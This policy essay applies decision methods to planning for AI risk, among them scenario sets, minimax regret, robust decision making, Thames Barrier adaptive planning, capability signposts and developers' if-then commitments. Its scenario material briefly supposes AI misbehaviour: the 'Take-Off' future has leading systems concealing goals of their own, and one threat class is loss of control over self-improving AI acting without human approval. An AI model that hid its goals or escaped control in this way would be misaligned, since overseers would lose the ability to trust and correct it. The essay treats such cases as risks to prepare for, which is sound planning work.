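A high-end scenario built from evidence gives a planner a single severe case. She can instead compare her plans across several futures and look for a plan that does reasonably well in all of them, without deciding how likely each future is. Which plan she chooses depends heavily on which futures she includes.

### Building a set of scenarios

Scenario planners begin with factors that are important and uncertain, such as how fast AI improves, and give each a few possible values. Each scenario is a combination of these values, often with a short story about how it could come about. Convergence Analysis cites the economist Anton Korinek, who varied only one factor. In his scenarios, AGI arrives in about five years or in about 20, or business continues as usual. Combining his three values with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe produces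 nine scenarios. CFG, a European think tank, arranges its scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is.

Adding factors soon produces more combinations than anyone can examine. When Hua and Belfield studied EU competition law under different AI futures, their factors could combine in 486 ways, so they considered each factor separately. This misses interactions between factors, such as when someone might want AGI to come later if making it safe is hard, but sooner if it is easy.

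Kilian and colleagues considered 14 factors, whose values could be combined in more than 15 million ways. They asked experts to forecast each factor, then used General Morphological Analysis, a computer method that accounts for which values are compatible, to find four scenarios representing clusters of answers. Convergence Analysis points out that these scenarios predict the future only as well as the experts do. A set of scenarios can therefore depend on forecasts even if nobody assigns it a probability.

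A set of scenarios can also be lopsided. In the mid-2000s, the US government used 15 National Planning Scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism, to work out what its emergency services should be able to do. Ding writes in *Situation Awareness through Feature Recognition* that the scenarios generally reflected suspected terrorist capabilities and known methods. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this skewed the list of capabilities towards terrorism at the expense of other threats. Counting how many of the 15 scenarios a capability helped with would have had much the same effect as assuming that 80% of future disasters would be terrorist attacks, without anyone having to state that assumption.

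Britain's pandemic planning had the opposite fault of concentrating on one leading threat, influenza. By considering scenarios in which a disease spreads in different ways, planners could have noticed that they had not allowed for transmission by people without symptoms, even if influenza remained the most likely pandemic. An official review later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios and looking more closely at how risks affect one another.

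One protection against bias is to choose the factors before writing any scenarios, then cover every combination. Mengesha and colleagues did this, and where several scenarios fitted a combination, they chose the more severe. This lets other people see how the scenarios were chosen. They may well object that someone still has to choose the factors, and that always taking the more severe scenario tilts the set towards disaster.

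Forecasts remain useful for deciding which scenarios to include. Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to use them to structure scenarios rather than as point estimates to optimise around. They recommend focusing on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially where preparation is lacking. Governments plan for a conflict over Taiwan this way, without first agreeing on its probability. In the running example, a planner could take an early-tail scenario at the end of 2027, one nearer the middle at the end of 2030, and a late one at the end of 2036.

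Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to answer conditional questions. A decision-maker who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance.

### The British and OECD scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for British policymakers. For the first edition, the Office identified five uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Removing the implausible or incoherent ones left 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The new edition treats job losses as a separate, sixth uncertainty and scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5.

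| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Limited adoption, and security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Freely available models nearly match the best, and attackers generally outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Allies share safety standards, and people stay involved in most work |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | AI displaces many office workers, and most profits go abroad |
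| Take-Off | Accelerates | Countries race, and leading systems conceal goals of their own |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier both have the lowest capability score, 1, but Slow Burn scores 4 on security and Open Frontier scores 2. A planner who chose a scenario by capability alone would miss this difference. Even Slow Burn is demanding for a cyber safeguard, because AI outperforms experts in cybersecurity by 2030. At the other extreme, the leading systems in Take-Off don't surpass experts at virtually all cognitive tasks until 2029, so a planner who wants to test a plan against such systems arriving in 2027 has to write another scenario.

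The Office does not estimate how likely the scenarios are. It also assumes no policy response by the British government, so that departments can test their own policies in each scenario. It suggests that departments work backwards from a future they want, check how a policy performs in all five scenarios, and introduce unexpected shocks. If a policy fails in the Take-Off scenario, the department must still decide how much to spend on fixing it.

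*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, describes four scenarios that differ mainly in whether progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress continues, by 2030 AI can do many professional computer tasks that would take a person a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. Hobbs and colleagues score each scenario on nine abilities, from language to robotics, and add eight variants, including a "forgetful" AI and one that works only in digital settings.

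Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to their four scenarios. They conclude that the evidence can't rule out any of them and advise policymakers to consider the full range. The experts they consulted expected performance in line with slowing or continuing progress, but all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so a planner has to add what attackers would do with it, how much harm would follow and what a safeguard would cost.

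The analysis uses information up to October 2025, and this cutoff matters most for the slowest scenario. The highest 80% time horizon rose from 25 minutes for GPT-5 to more than three hours by May 2026. Progress could still stall, but now at a higher level of capability.

### The worst-case rule

Suppose the planner in the running example can build her safeguard with a crash programme that finishes by the end of 2027, build it with a staged programme that finishes by the end of 2029, or wait until the danger looks closer. The costs below include the programme and any losses before the safeguard is ready.

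| Plan (invented, $ million) | Arrival in 2027 | Arrival in 2030 | Arrival in 2036 | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Staged programme | 72 | 12 | 12 | 72 |
| Waiting | 102 | 42 | 5 | 102 |

Under the worst-case rule, she compares only the highest cost of each plan and chooses the crash programme because its highest cost is the lowest. Sarma and colleagues observe that planning for challenging scenarios often produces tools that also work well in easier ones. The crash programme works in all of these futures, but it costs about four times as much as the staged one if the capability arrives in 2030, and ten times as much as waiting if it arrives in 2036.

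The rule also depends heavily on the worst scenario in the set. Suppose the planner adds a future in which the capability arrives in early 2027, before anyone could build a safeguard, and causes a loss of $100 million whatever she does. The crash programme would then cost $150 million, the staged one $112 million and waiting $105 million. Under the worst-case rule, she would now wait, only because waiting adds the least spending to a loss she can't prevent.

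### Minimax regret

Regret is the gap between a plan's result in a given future and the best result any available plan would have had there. If C(a, s) is the cost of plan a in scenario s, then

regret(a, s) = C(a, s) − lowest cost of any plan in s

The minimax regret rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. If the capability arrives in 2027, the crash programme is best at $50 million, so the staged programme's regret is 72 − 50, or $22 million.

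| Plan (invented, $ million) | Regret in 2027 | Regret in 2030 | Regret in 2036 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 0 | 38 | 45 | 45 |
| Staged programme | 22 | 0 | 7 | 22 |
| Waiting | 52 | 30 | 0 | 52 |

The rule favours the staged programme. It still favours that programme if she adds the unpreventable disaster, where the regrets are 45, 7 and 0, because regret excludes harm that is the same under every plan. This suits a planner better than the worst-case rule, since she can only choose between plans she could carry out.

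The weakness of minimax regret is that the ranking of two plans can depend on a third. Suppose a contractor offers to keep an emergency team ready for $20 million a year until the capability arrives, and then to deal with it at no extra charge. Starting in December 2026, this would cost $20 million, $80 million or $200 million, depending on the arrival date. The lowest cost in 2027 is now 20 instead of 50, which changes the regrets:

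| Plan (invented, $ million) | Regret in 2027 | Regret in 2030 | Regret in 2036 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 30 | 38 | 45 | 45 |
| Staged programme | 52 | 0 | 7 | 52 |
| Waiting | 82 | 30 | 0 | 82 |
| Contractor | 0 | 68 | 195 | 195 |

Adding the contractor's offer moves the crash programme ahead of the staged programme and into first place, although neither programme's costs have changed. The offer itself ranks last of the four options under this rule. Someone who favoured the crash programme could add the offer to the list just to get this result. A planner who uses the rule should include only options she would seriously consider, then remove them one at a time to see whether the answer changes.

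### Agreeing on a plan without agreeing on a probability

The planner can also ask how likely early arrival would have to be to justify the crash programme. Let p be the probability of arrival in 2027. The crash programme always costs 50, while the expected cost of the staged one is

72p + 12(1 − p) = 12 + 60p

The crash programme costs $38 million more to carry out and avoids a $60 million loss, so it is worth the money only if p, the probability of that loss, is above 38/60, or about 63%. By a similar calculation, waiting beats the staged programme only if the probability of arrival in 2036 is above 30/37, or about 81%.

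The five invented forecasters from earlier show how much disagreement this allows. In the next table, the 2027 scenario means arrival by December 2027, the 2030 scenario means arrival after December 2027 but by December 2032, and the 2036 scenario means anything later.

| Forecaster (invented) | 2027 | 2030 | 2036 | Expected cost, crash | Expected cost, staged | Expected cost, waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
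| A | 15% | 75% | 10% | 50 | 21.0 | 47.3 |
| B | 7% | 63% | 30% | 50 | 16.2 | 35.1 |
| C | 2% | 46% | 52% | 50 | 13.2 | 24.0 |
| D | 1% | 26% | 73% | 50 | 12.6 | 15.6 |
| E | 0% | 15% | 85% | 50 | 12.0 | 10.6 |

All five would reject the crash programme, and four would choose the staged one. E would rather wait. But on E's forecast the staged programme would cost about $1.5 million more than waiting, so E might accept it as cheap insurance. They don't have to settle whether the chance of arrival by December 2027 is 15% or zero.

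This agreement depends on the size of the loss. If arrival in 2027 would cost an extra $600 million under the staged programme instead of $60 million, the crash programme would be worth the money at any probability of that arrival above about 6%. A and B would then want it and the other three would not. When the possible loss is a catastrophe, planners may therefore end up arguing about the size of the damage instead of the dates.

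### Robust decision making

Robust decision making lets a planner vary the losses as well as the dates. As Hinkel and colleagues describe it, analysts often use a simulation model to generate many futures, then look for plans that perform well in most of them. They may judge a plan by its cost, its regret or how easy it is to reverse, for example.

The running example is small enough to work through by hand:

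1. **Set up the problem.** The planner and the people affected agree on which plans to compare, what is uncertain, how to calculate the results and what counts as good enough. Here, the capability may arrive in 2027, 2030 or 2036, and the losses before a safeguard is ready may be half, equal to, twice or three times those in the cost table. A plan is good enough in a future if its regret there is no more than $25 million.
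2. **Test every plan in every future.** Three dates and four sizes of loss make 12 futures. The crash programme is good enough in four of them, the staged programme in ten and waiting in six.
3. **Find out where the best plan fails.** The staged programme fails when the capability arrives in 2027 and the losses are two or three times as large. An analyst with thousands of futures would use a computer to look for conditions like these.
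4. **Improve the plan and test it again.** Suppose that $3 million would pay for the staff and legal powers to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, and that this would prevent three-quarters of the losses before the staged safeguard is ready. The staged programme with this fallback is good enough in all 12 futures.
5. **Decide whether the remaining weaknesses are acceptable.** If the capability arrives in 2027 and losses are three times as large, the improved plan costs $60 million and the crash programme only $50 million. The people responsible can now discuss how likely that future is and whether the extra $10 million matters to them.

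The fourth step differs most from choosing from a fixed list. The worst-case and regret rules could only rank the three original plans, but searching for the weakness of one of them led to a better plan.

Robust decision making still has some of the problems of the simpler rules. It uses regret here, so adding the fallback makes each of the other plans good enough in one fewer future. The counts also depend on which futures the planner includes. The original staged programme was good enough in ten of the 12, but this doesn't mean it had a ten in 12 chance of success. Including more futures with arrival in 2027 would have made it look worse.

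The method also needs a believable way to calculate results. Coastal engineers can simulate how often waves will overtop a wall of a given height, but nobody has a comparably tested model of how much a licensing law or a shutdown power would reduce the harm from AI. An error in estimating that reduction would affect the results for every future in the analysis. In the example, most of the case for the fallback depends on the invented figure of three-quarters.

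### Info-gap analysis

Info-gap analysis, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, compares plans by how wrong an estimate can be before they fail. The planner starts with her best estimate and sets a minimum acceptable result. For each plan, she finds the largest error in the estimate that still leaves the result acceptable, and prefers the plan that withstands the largest error.

Suppose her best estimate of the arrival date is December 2032, and she wants to keep total costs to $40 million or less. If the capability arrives two years early, waiting costs $42 million, which is over her limit. The staged programme has the safeguard ready three years before the estimated date, so it costs $12 million if the capability arrives up to three years early. If each further year adds $30 million in losses, the staged programme stays within the limit as long as the capability arrives no more than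 about three years and 11 months early. The crash programme costs $50 million whenever the capability arrives, so it never meets the limit. She would therefore choose the staged programme. If she raised the limit to $50 million, she would choose the crash programme, which would stay within the new limit even if the capability arrived five years early.

The main criticism, pressed by the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, is that info-gap analysis works outwards from an estimate that may be badly wrong. With a $40 million limit, the staged programme comes out best because it can withstand an error of almost four years. Arrival in December 2027 would be five years earlier than estimated, so the comparison leaves out the $72 million that the staged programme would then cost. Under deep uncertainty, a planner has little reason to assume that the truth lies close to her estimate. Info-gap analysis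 is more useful when she has a fairly good estimate and wants to know how much an error would matter.

### A pilot for AI crises

Mengesha and colleagues combined several of these ideas in August 2026, in a pilot of capability-based planning for governments. They asked which government capabilities would help across a varied set of AI crises, rather than ranking threats. Their method needs no estimate of likelihood, whereas Britain's official risk assessment leaves out risks below a minimum likelihood.

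They chose four classes of threat and varied three factors with two possible values within each:

| Threat class | First factor | Second factor | Third factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Few or many have the capability | Tangible or intangible harm | AI has or hasn't begun improving itself |
| Concentration of power | Intended or unintended | Legitimate or illegitimate use | AI acts alone or with human approval |
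| AI and biology | Intended or unintended | Legitimate or illegitimate use | Few or many have the capability |
| AI and cyberattacks | Intended or unintended | Few or many have the capability | AI acts alone or with human approval |

Two values for each of three factors make eight combinations per class, or 32 in all. But Mengesha and colleagues give the size of the finished set as 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another.

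They defined a capability as an action that a government can take on a particular target, such as containing a model's deployment. For each scenario, they judged whether the capability was relevant, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They then rated its effectiveness and its side effects on three-point scales. Five decision rules turned these ratings into priorities:

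| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No-regret | helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | helps at least partly, at a cost only in money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | helps at least partly and has no substitute, in a scenario that threatens human existence |

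The no-regret rule doesn't calculate regret in the sense used above. Each rule scores a capability by the share of scenarios in which it counts.

Most of the rules produced similar rankings. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came at or near the top under nearly all of them. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which containing deployment came first with 0.32, as it was decisive in about a third of crises. Mobilising institutions scored only 0.04 under that rule because coordination helped in many crises but rarely decided one. If the overall pattern held in a larger study, a government could start improving coordination before deciding how much risk to accept.

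The pilot also suggested that four capabilities matter only in scenarios that threaten human existence. All four involve containing computing power, models, their deployment or infrastructure. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities and had no substitute for any of them. A government with 11 of those 12 might still fail, so the number of capabilities it has would be a poor measure of how well prepared it is.

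A pilot this small can establish very little about what governments should build. The researchers supplied all the ratings themselves, at most two for each of the 13 capabilities, and don't claim that they are reliable or representative. The other 52 capabilities on their list could easily include some that would rank above coordination. A single judgement can also change a score a lot. Mobilising institutions scored 0.04, which is one scenario out of 28, so one more "decisive" rating would have doubled its score. Only seven scenarios threatened human existence, so no capability could score more than 0.25 under the worst-case rule, and the ranking there rests on very few judgements.

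The agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it would be if the rules were independent. Anything that counts under the decisive-only or do-no-harm rule also counts under the no-regret rule, and anything that counts under the worst-case rule also counts under the load-bearing rule. All five also use the same effectiveness ratings, so if the researchers were too optimistic about coordination, its rank would rise under several rules at once. A better test would be to have many experts rate the capabilities independently and check whether the rankings still agreed.

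Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the scenarios unweighted is a choice, because the weights then depend on which scenarios are in the set. They compared their set with the British government's five futures and found that every scenario could occur in at least two of those futures. But only 14% of the scenarios were compatible with Slow Burn, the future in which AI progress slows, so the rankings are a poor guide to what a government would need in that case.

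## Lead times, safety margins and triggers for revision

A planner who has settled on a design case, by whatever method, still has to check whether she can meet it. The last date on which she can begin work is

latest start = arrival date in the design case − lead time

In the running example, a planner who tolerates a 5% chance of being caught unprepared needs a working safeguard by December 2027. If the safeguard takes 24 months to build, she should have started in December 2025, a year before the forecast was made.

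| Lead time (invented) | Latest start for December 2027 | Ready if begun in December 2026 | Chance that the capability has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | September 2027 | March 2027 | about 1% |
| 12 months | December 2026 | December 2027 | 5% |
| 24 months | December 2025 | December 2028 | 15% |
| 36 months | December 2024 | December 2029 | 25% |

The 1% and 15% figures come from assuming that the probability rises evenly between the dates in the invented forecast. The earlier harm figures were a 2.1% chance of catastrophe if the safeguard is late and 0.1% otherwise. With those figures, a 15% chance of being late makes the overall risk of catastrophe 0.4%, twice what the people affected will accept.

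### Closing the gap

The planner can shorten the work, add an interim measure, slow the hazard or accept more risk.

A 12-month version of the safeguard would cut the chance of being late to 5%, but it may protect less well. If the chance of catastrophe with this version in place is 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the overall risk is about 0.3%. That is better than 0.4% but still over the limit, so she would have to keep improving the safeguard after December 2027.

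An interim measure has to be ready early to be of much use. It would need to remove two-thirds of the harm that a late safeguard adds if it were in place immediately, and 80% if it took until June 2027. If it took until December 2027, the 5% chance of an earlier arrival would already have used up the whole tolerance, and the measure would have to work perfectly from then on.

Efforts to delay a hazardous capability work if they slow every developer who might reach it first. A 12-month delay for all of them would lower the chance that the capability arrives by December 2028 from 15% to 5%. OpenAI was able to delay Astra, but this did not delay its competitors' models.

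If none of this is enough, the planner has to ask the people who set the tolerance whether they will accept 0.4%. She shouldn't make that decision for them by quietly adopting a later design case.

### A margin for late work

The figures in the table apply only if the work finishes on time. Between December 2027 and December 2029, each month of overrun adds about 0.8 percentage points to the chance of being caught unprepared. If there is a one in three chance that the 12-month safeguard takes 18 months, the chance of being caught unprepared is two-thirds of 5% plus one-third of 10%, or 6.7%. To bring it back to 5%, the planner has to aim to finish in September 2027, a margin of three months.

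Overruns of this kind are common, so she should ask how long similar projects actually took. London's flood planners originally allowed five years to plan higher defences on the lower Thames. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, they now allow 10 to 15.

### How London plans for a rising sea

The Thames Barrier protects London from storm tides. After the North Sea flood of 1953, the barrier and the defences that go with it took 30 years to plan and build. Planners who waited for a dangerous sea level before starting on a replacement would therefore be decades late. Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, described how the Thames Estuary 2100 plan would deal with this:

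1. Choose indicators of change that people can measure, such as the average sea level.
2. For each indicator, find the threshold at which the existing defences no longer give enough protection.
3. List the measures that could deal with it, and estimate the lead time of each.
4. Project when the indicator will reach the threshold, and subtract the lead time. The result is the "decision point", the date by which someone must decide to go ahead.
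5. Keep measuring, and recalculate the decision point when the indicator changes faster or slower than expected.

Because the projection is uncertain, Ramsbottom and Reeder set the decision point earlier than the best estimate suggests, in case the rise is faster than projected. Planning against the early tail of an AI forecast is the same precaution.

A modest change in pace can greatly change how long planners have to decide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 30 centimetres above today's sea level and the lead time is 30 years. If the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, it reaches the threshold in 60 years, and planners have 30 years to decide. If it rises 50% faster, by 7.5 millimetres a year, it reaches the threshold in 40 years, and they have only ten years, a third as long.

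The Environment Agency, which leads the plan, has seven options for the long-term future of the Thames Barrier, including improving the present one and building another downstream. The Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* sets a deadline of 2040 for choosing an option and 2070 for having it in operation. Four of the options have very similar balances of costs and benefits, so there is little reason to choose now. But land along the estuary is in great demand and planning procedures are slow, so the Agency intends to secure the right to the land for every option until it has chosen one.

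Ramsbottom and Reeder suggested other ways to keep options open, such as building new walls on foundations strong enough to support higher ones and designing barriers so that engineers can convert them later. They also recommended starting some design work early, purely to shorten the remaining lead time.

If projections change, the Agency may set earlier deadlines for building the defences, but the plan keeps their required heights the same. An AI planner can likewise design a safeguard for a stated level of capability and change only the deadline. Engineers then don't have to redesign the safeguard each time a forecaster revises a median.

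The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. In the first full review, the sea was rising at about the rate the original plan had anticipated. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that this gave no reason to change the 2070 date. But the Agency moved the deadline for choosing an option from 2050 to 2040, because planning and approval would take longer than it had estimated.

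The existing defences also have tighter limits than planners had assumed. The barrier can close only so many times a year, because each closure takes time away from maintenance. In 2008 the plan assumed a limit of 70 closures a year, but Brand and Haigh give it as an average of 50. A lower limit means London has to raise the walls upstream sooner, so that the barrier can stay open for more high tides. The Agency has moved the deadline for raising the walls from 2065 to 2050, though the lower limit may not be the only reason.

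AI planners would need to review their plans much more often than the Agency does. The Agency's checks are five years apart, which is a sixth of the 30 years between its decision deadline and the date when the new defences must work. For a safeguard that takes 24 months, the same proportion means a check every four months.

### What waiting is worth

Hinkel and colleagues point out that flexible designs often cost more than inflexible ones, and that expected damage grows while a decision is on hold. But a planner who keeps her options open may learn something that saves her from building the wrong thing. Planners can compare these costs and benefits using real-options analysis, a form of cost-benefit analysis that allows for new information. Nicholls, Lowe and colleagues (2026) add that people must make many coastal decisions before the uncertainty shrinks much.

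A planner needs learning scenarios to estimate the value of waiting. *Learning Scenarios* gives the example of projecting sea level from 2050 onwards on the assumption that it has risen 40 centimetres by then. An ordinary projection covers the whole century using only what is known today.

Suppose, in the running example, that the 24-month safeguard costs $40 million and that lacking it when it is needed costs $200 million. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that research will show by December 2027 that the capability can't cause the harm people fear, making the safeguard unnecessary. These figures are invented.

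| Plan (invented, $ million) | Expected spending | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the whole safeguard now | 40 | 0.7 × 15% × 200 = 21 | 61 |
| Wait a year, then build if necessary | 0.7 × 40 = 28 | 0.7 × 25% × 200 = 35 | 63 |
| Start the slow parts now for $10 million, then finish if necessary | 10 + 0.7 × 30 = 31 | 21 | 52 |

Waiting saves an average of $12 million in spending but adds $14 million in expected losses, because the safeguard would be ready a year later. Starting with the parts that take longest saves less, $9 million, but causes no delay. This plan is the best one here because the first year's work is cheap. If that work cost $35 million of the $40 million, the plan would save only $1.5 million.

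The result also depends on how much the planner expects to learn. If the research were inconclusive, waiting would cost $75 million, $14 million more than building at once. Coastal planners have often guessed how much they will learn. Hinkel and colleagues describe one analysis that assumed planners in 2040 would know either exactly how the sea would rise or no more than they do today. Another took its rate of learning from the change between the British projections of 2002 and 2009. Völz and Hinkel (2023), in *Climate learning scenarios for adaptation decision analyses*, reviewed such methods and concluded that most had little basis in climate science. *Sea Level Rise Learning Scenarios for Adaptive Decision-Making Based on IPCC AR6* (2023) warns that poor learning scenarios may bias decisions.

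An AI planner has even less evidence about how much she will learn by waiting. She could look at how far forecasts moved in past years, but they have moved in both directions, and more data on the same benchmarks may not tell her whether a capability is dangerous in practice. It would be safer to calculate the value of waiting with and without useful news, and to be wary of any plan that is worthwhile only if the news arrives in time.

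### Signposts that come too late

A signpost is useful only if the warning it gives is longer than the remaining lead time. The warning starts when someone notices that a model has passed the signpost, which may be well after it happened. If a developer tests its models every three months, a model could pass the signpost just after one test and go unnoticed until the next.

Suppose the dangerous level is H and the measured level doubles every D months. If the safeguard needs another R months and tests are I months apart, the signpost has to be no higher than

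H × 2^(−(R + I)/D)

In the following invented example, the danger begins at a time horizon of 160 hours and tests are three months apart.

| Remaining lead time (invented) | Highest useful signpost if the time horizon doubles every 4 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 34 hours | 20 hours |
| 12 months | 12 hours | 5 hours |
| 24 months | 1.5 hours | 19 minutes |

Models have already passed most of these levels, since Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 16 hours or more by March 2026. If 160 hours were the dangerous level, a planner whose safeguard takes 24 months to prepare would have no earlier level left to wait for and would have to start on the basis of a forecast.

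That model does not appear to have reached the 34-hour signpost yet. But METR's interval for the model extended to 55 hours, so she could have missed this signpost as well.

More frequent testing allows a higher signpost, which causes fewer false alarms. With six months of work left and a doubling time of four months, annual tests would require a signpost at seven hours, compared with 34 hours for quarterly tests. Sarma and colleagues also consider annual assessments too slow if transformative capabilities could arrive in the late 2020s, and want monitoring that tracks several indicators in real time. They consider automation of AI research the most relevant indicator of a sudden jump. AI companies can measure it best, but each may hesitate to publish its results if the others don't, because of competitors and regulators.

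Shortening the remaining lead time helps more than testing more often. If the planner completes the first 18 months of work on a 24-month safeguard in advance, she can move her signpost from 1.5 hours to 34 hours. This is the main reason to start with the slowest work. Without that early work, she has to either build the whole safeguard based on a forecast or act too late.

Some policies that seem able to wait for evidence, such as help for displaced workers, also have long lead times. Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance need years of legislative and administrative work, so governments have to prepare them before they know whether they will use them.

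Measurements can't replace forecasts altogether. Ramsbottom and Reeder warned that a change may not appear in monitoring results until it is too late to respond, and advised flood planners to stay in close contact with the scientists who predict such changes.

### If-then commitments

AI developers use if-then commitments as signposts. A company promises to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first such frameworks in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies had followed by mid-2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how the frameworks worked at that time. The Forum is an industry body whose members then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

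Under a typical framework, when a model crosses a capability threshold, such as Meta's example of PhD-level knowledge of biology, the company must then decide whether its safeguards are good enough to justify releasing the model or continuing to train it.

Mengesha and colleagues see an advantage in this arrangement because it settles who will act, and how, without anyone having to predict when. The Forum also claims that the arrangement avoids both spending on safeguards too early and applying them too late.

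That claim holds only if the company can build the safeguard quickly or will hold the model back until it is ready. If securing a model takes 24 months and the company discovers the need when it tests the finished model, it faces a two-year pause. Waiting would mean losing revenue, while going ahead without the safeguard would put the public at risk. A company with an if-then commitment therefore still needs a forecast unless its promise to pause is credible, and Anthropic's decision to drop its unconditional pledge shows how such a promise can weaken. The timeline estimates in the EU's Code of Practice are useful partly because companies have to look ahead to make them, before a test shows that a safeguard is needed.

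Several of the 2025 frameworks also let the required safeguards depend on competitors. OpenAI could relax its requirements if another company had released a comparable model without comparable protection. It had to confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, say so publicly and stay more protective than that company. Google wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them. A planner outside these companies therefore can't be sure which safeguards will follow when a model crosses a threshold.

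Some frameworks also count only the risk that a model adds to what is already available. The Forum warns that many small additions can then accumulate, which it calls "risk creep". A long-term plan that counts risk this way might never trigger its response, because no single model adds enough.

### Acting before the threshold is certain

Tests rarely show exactly when a model crosses a threshold, so a company can either wait for proof or apply the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Under the cost-ratio rule from earlier, if leaving a dangerous model unprotected is nine times as bad as protecting a harmless one, the company should apply the safeguards once it thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has crossed the threshold.

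OpenAI has used this kind of precaution in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, treated the new model as "High" in cyber capability, although OpenAI had not established that it had reached that level. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the next level, "Critical". *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that on 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first "Critical" model.

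The two classifications came just under seven months apart. That was long enough to restrict access or strengthen test environments, but it is short for safeguards that need new buildings, specialised hardware or changes in the law. Protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers someone would need to copy it) from a determined state could require all of these, along with carefully vetted staff. If that took 24 months, OpenAI would have had to begin by September 2024 to finish by the day it classified Astra as "Critical". A planner who waited until OpenAI first treated a model as "High" would have started 17 months too late.

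One case can't establish how long the next such interval will be. The dates are also those of OpenAI's decisions, and the capabilities may have appeared somewhat earlier. Because the "High" rating was precautionary, a company that insisted on proof might have had even less warning. The pace also surprised outside observers. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described models as having only a limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own in fields that affect national security.

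### Should a signpost trigger action automatically?

Sarma and colleagues caution against using indicators to trigger responses automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks that were meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They argue that people struggle to specify a threshold in advance, dispute its importance when a model crosses it, and can't foresee the right response. In their view, indicators are useful for organising regular assessments and giving people a shared vocabulary.

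They nevertheless recommend explicit triggers for reassessment, such as an AI system completing several-week software projects without help, or AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise any assumption that advanced AI is still far off. The two recommendations are compatible, since a trigger can require people to reconsider a plan without dictating what they decide.

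The case for committing to more than a review is that reviews take time and let people reason their way to convenient conclusions, which thresholds are meant to prevent. Mengesha and colleagues point out that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block joint action, as they have in climate negotiations. They want governments to revisit their plans whenever conditions reach signposts agreed beforehand, because officials otherwise tend to react to whichever risk is getting attention. The past milestones that Sarma and colleagues mention are weak evidence against trip wires, since few governments had promised to act when AI passed an examination.

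The less harm a false alarm would do, the more automatic the response should be. More frequent testing, extra security staff and a temporary limit on access are easy to reverse, so a planner can make them automatic. Licensing an entire industry is hard to reverse, so it deserves a fresh decision. For measures in between, she can set a default. In the running example, she might agree with the government that work on the emergency shutdown powers will begin within 30 days of a signpost appearing, unless a named minister publishes a reason for waiting.
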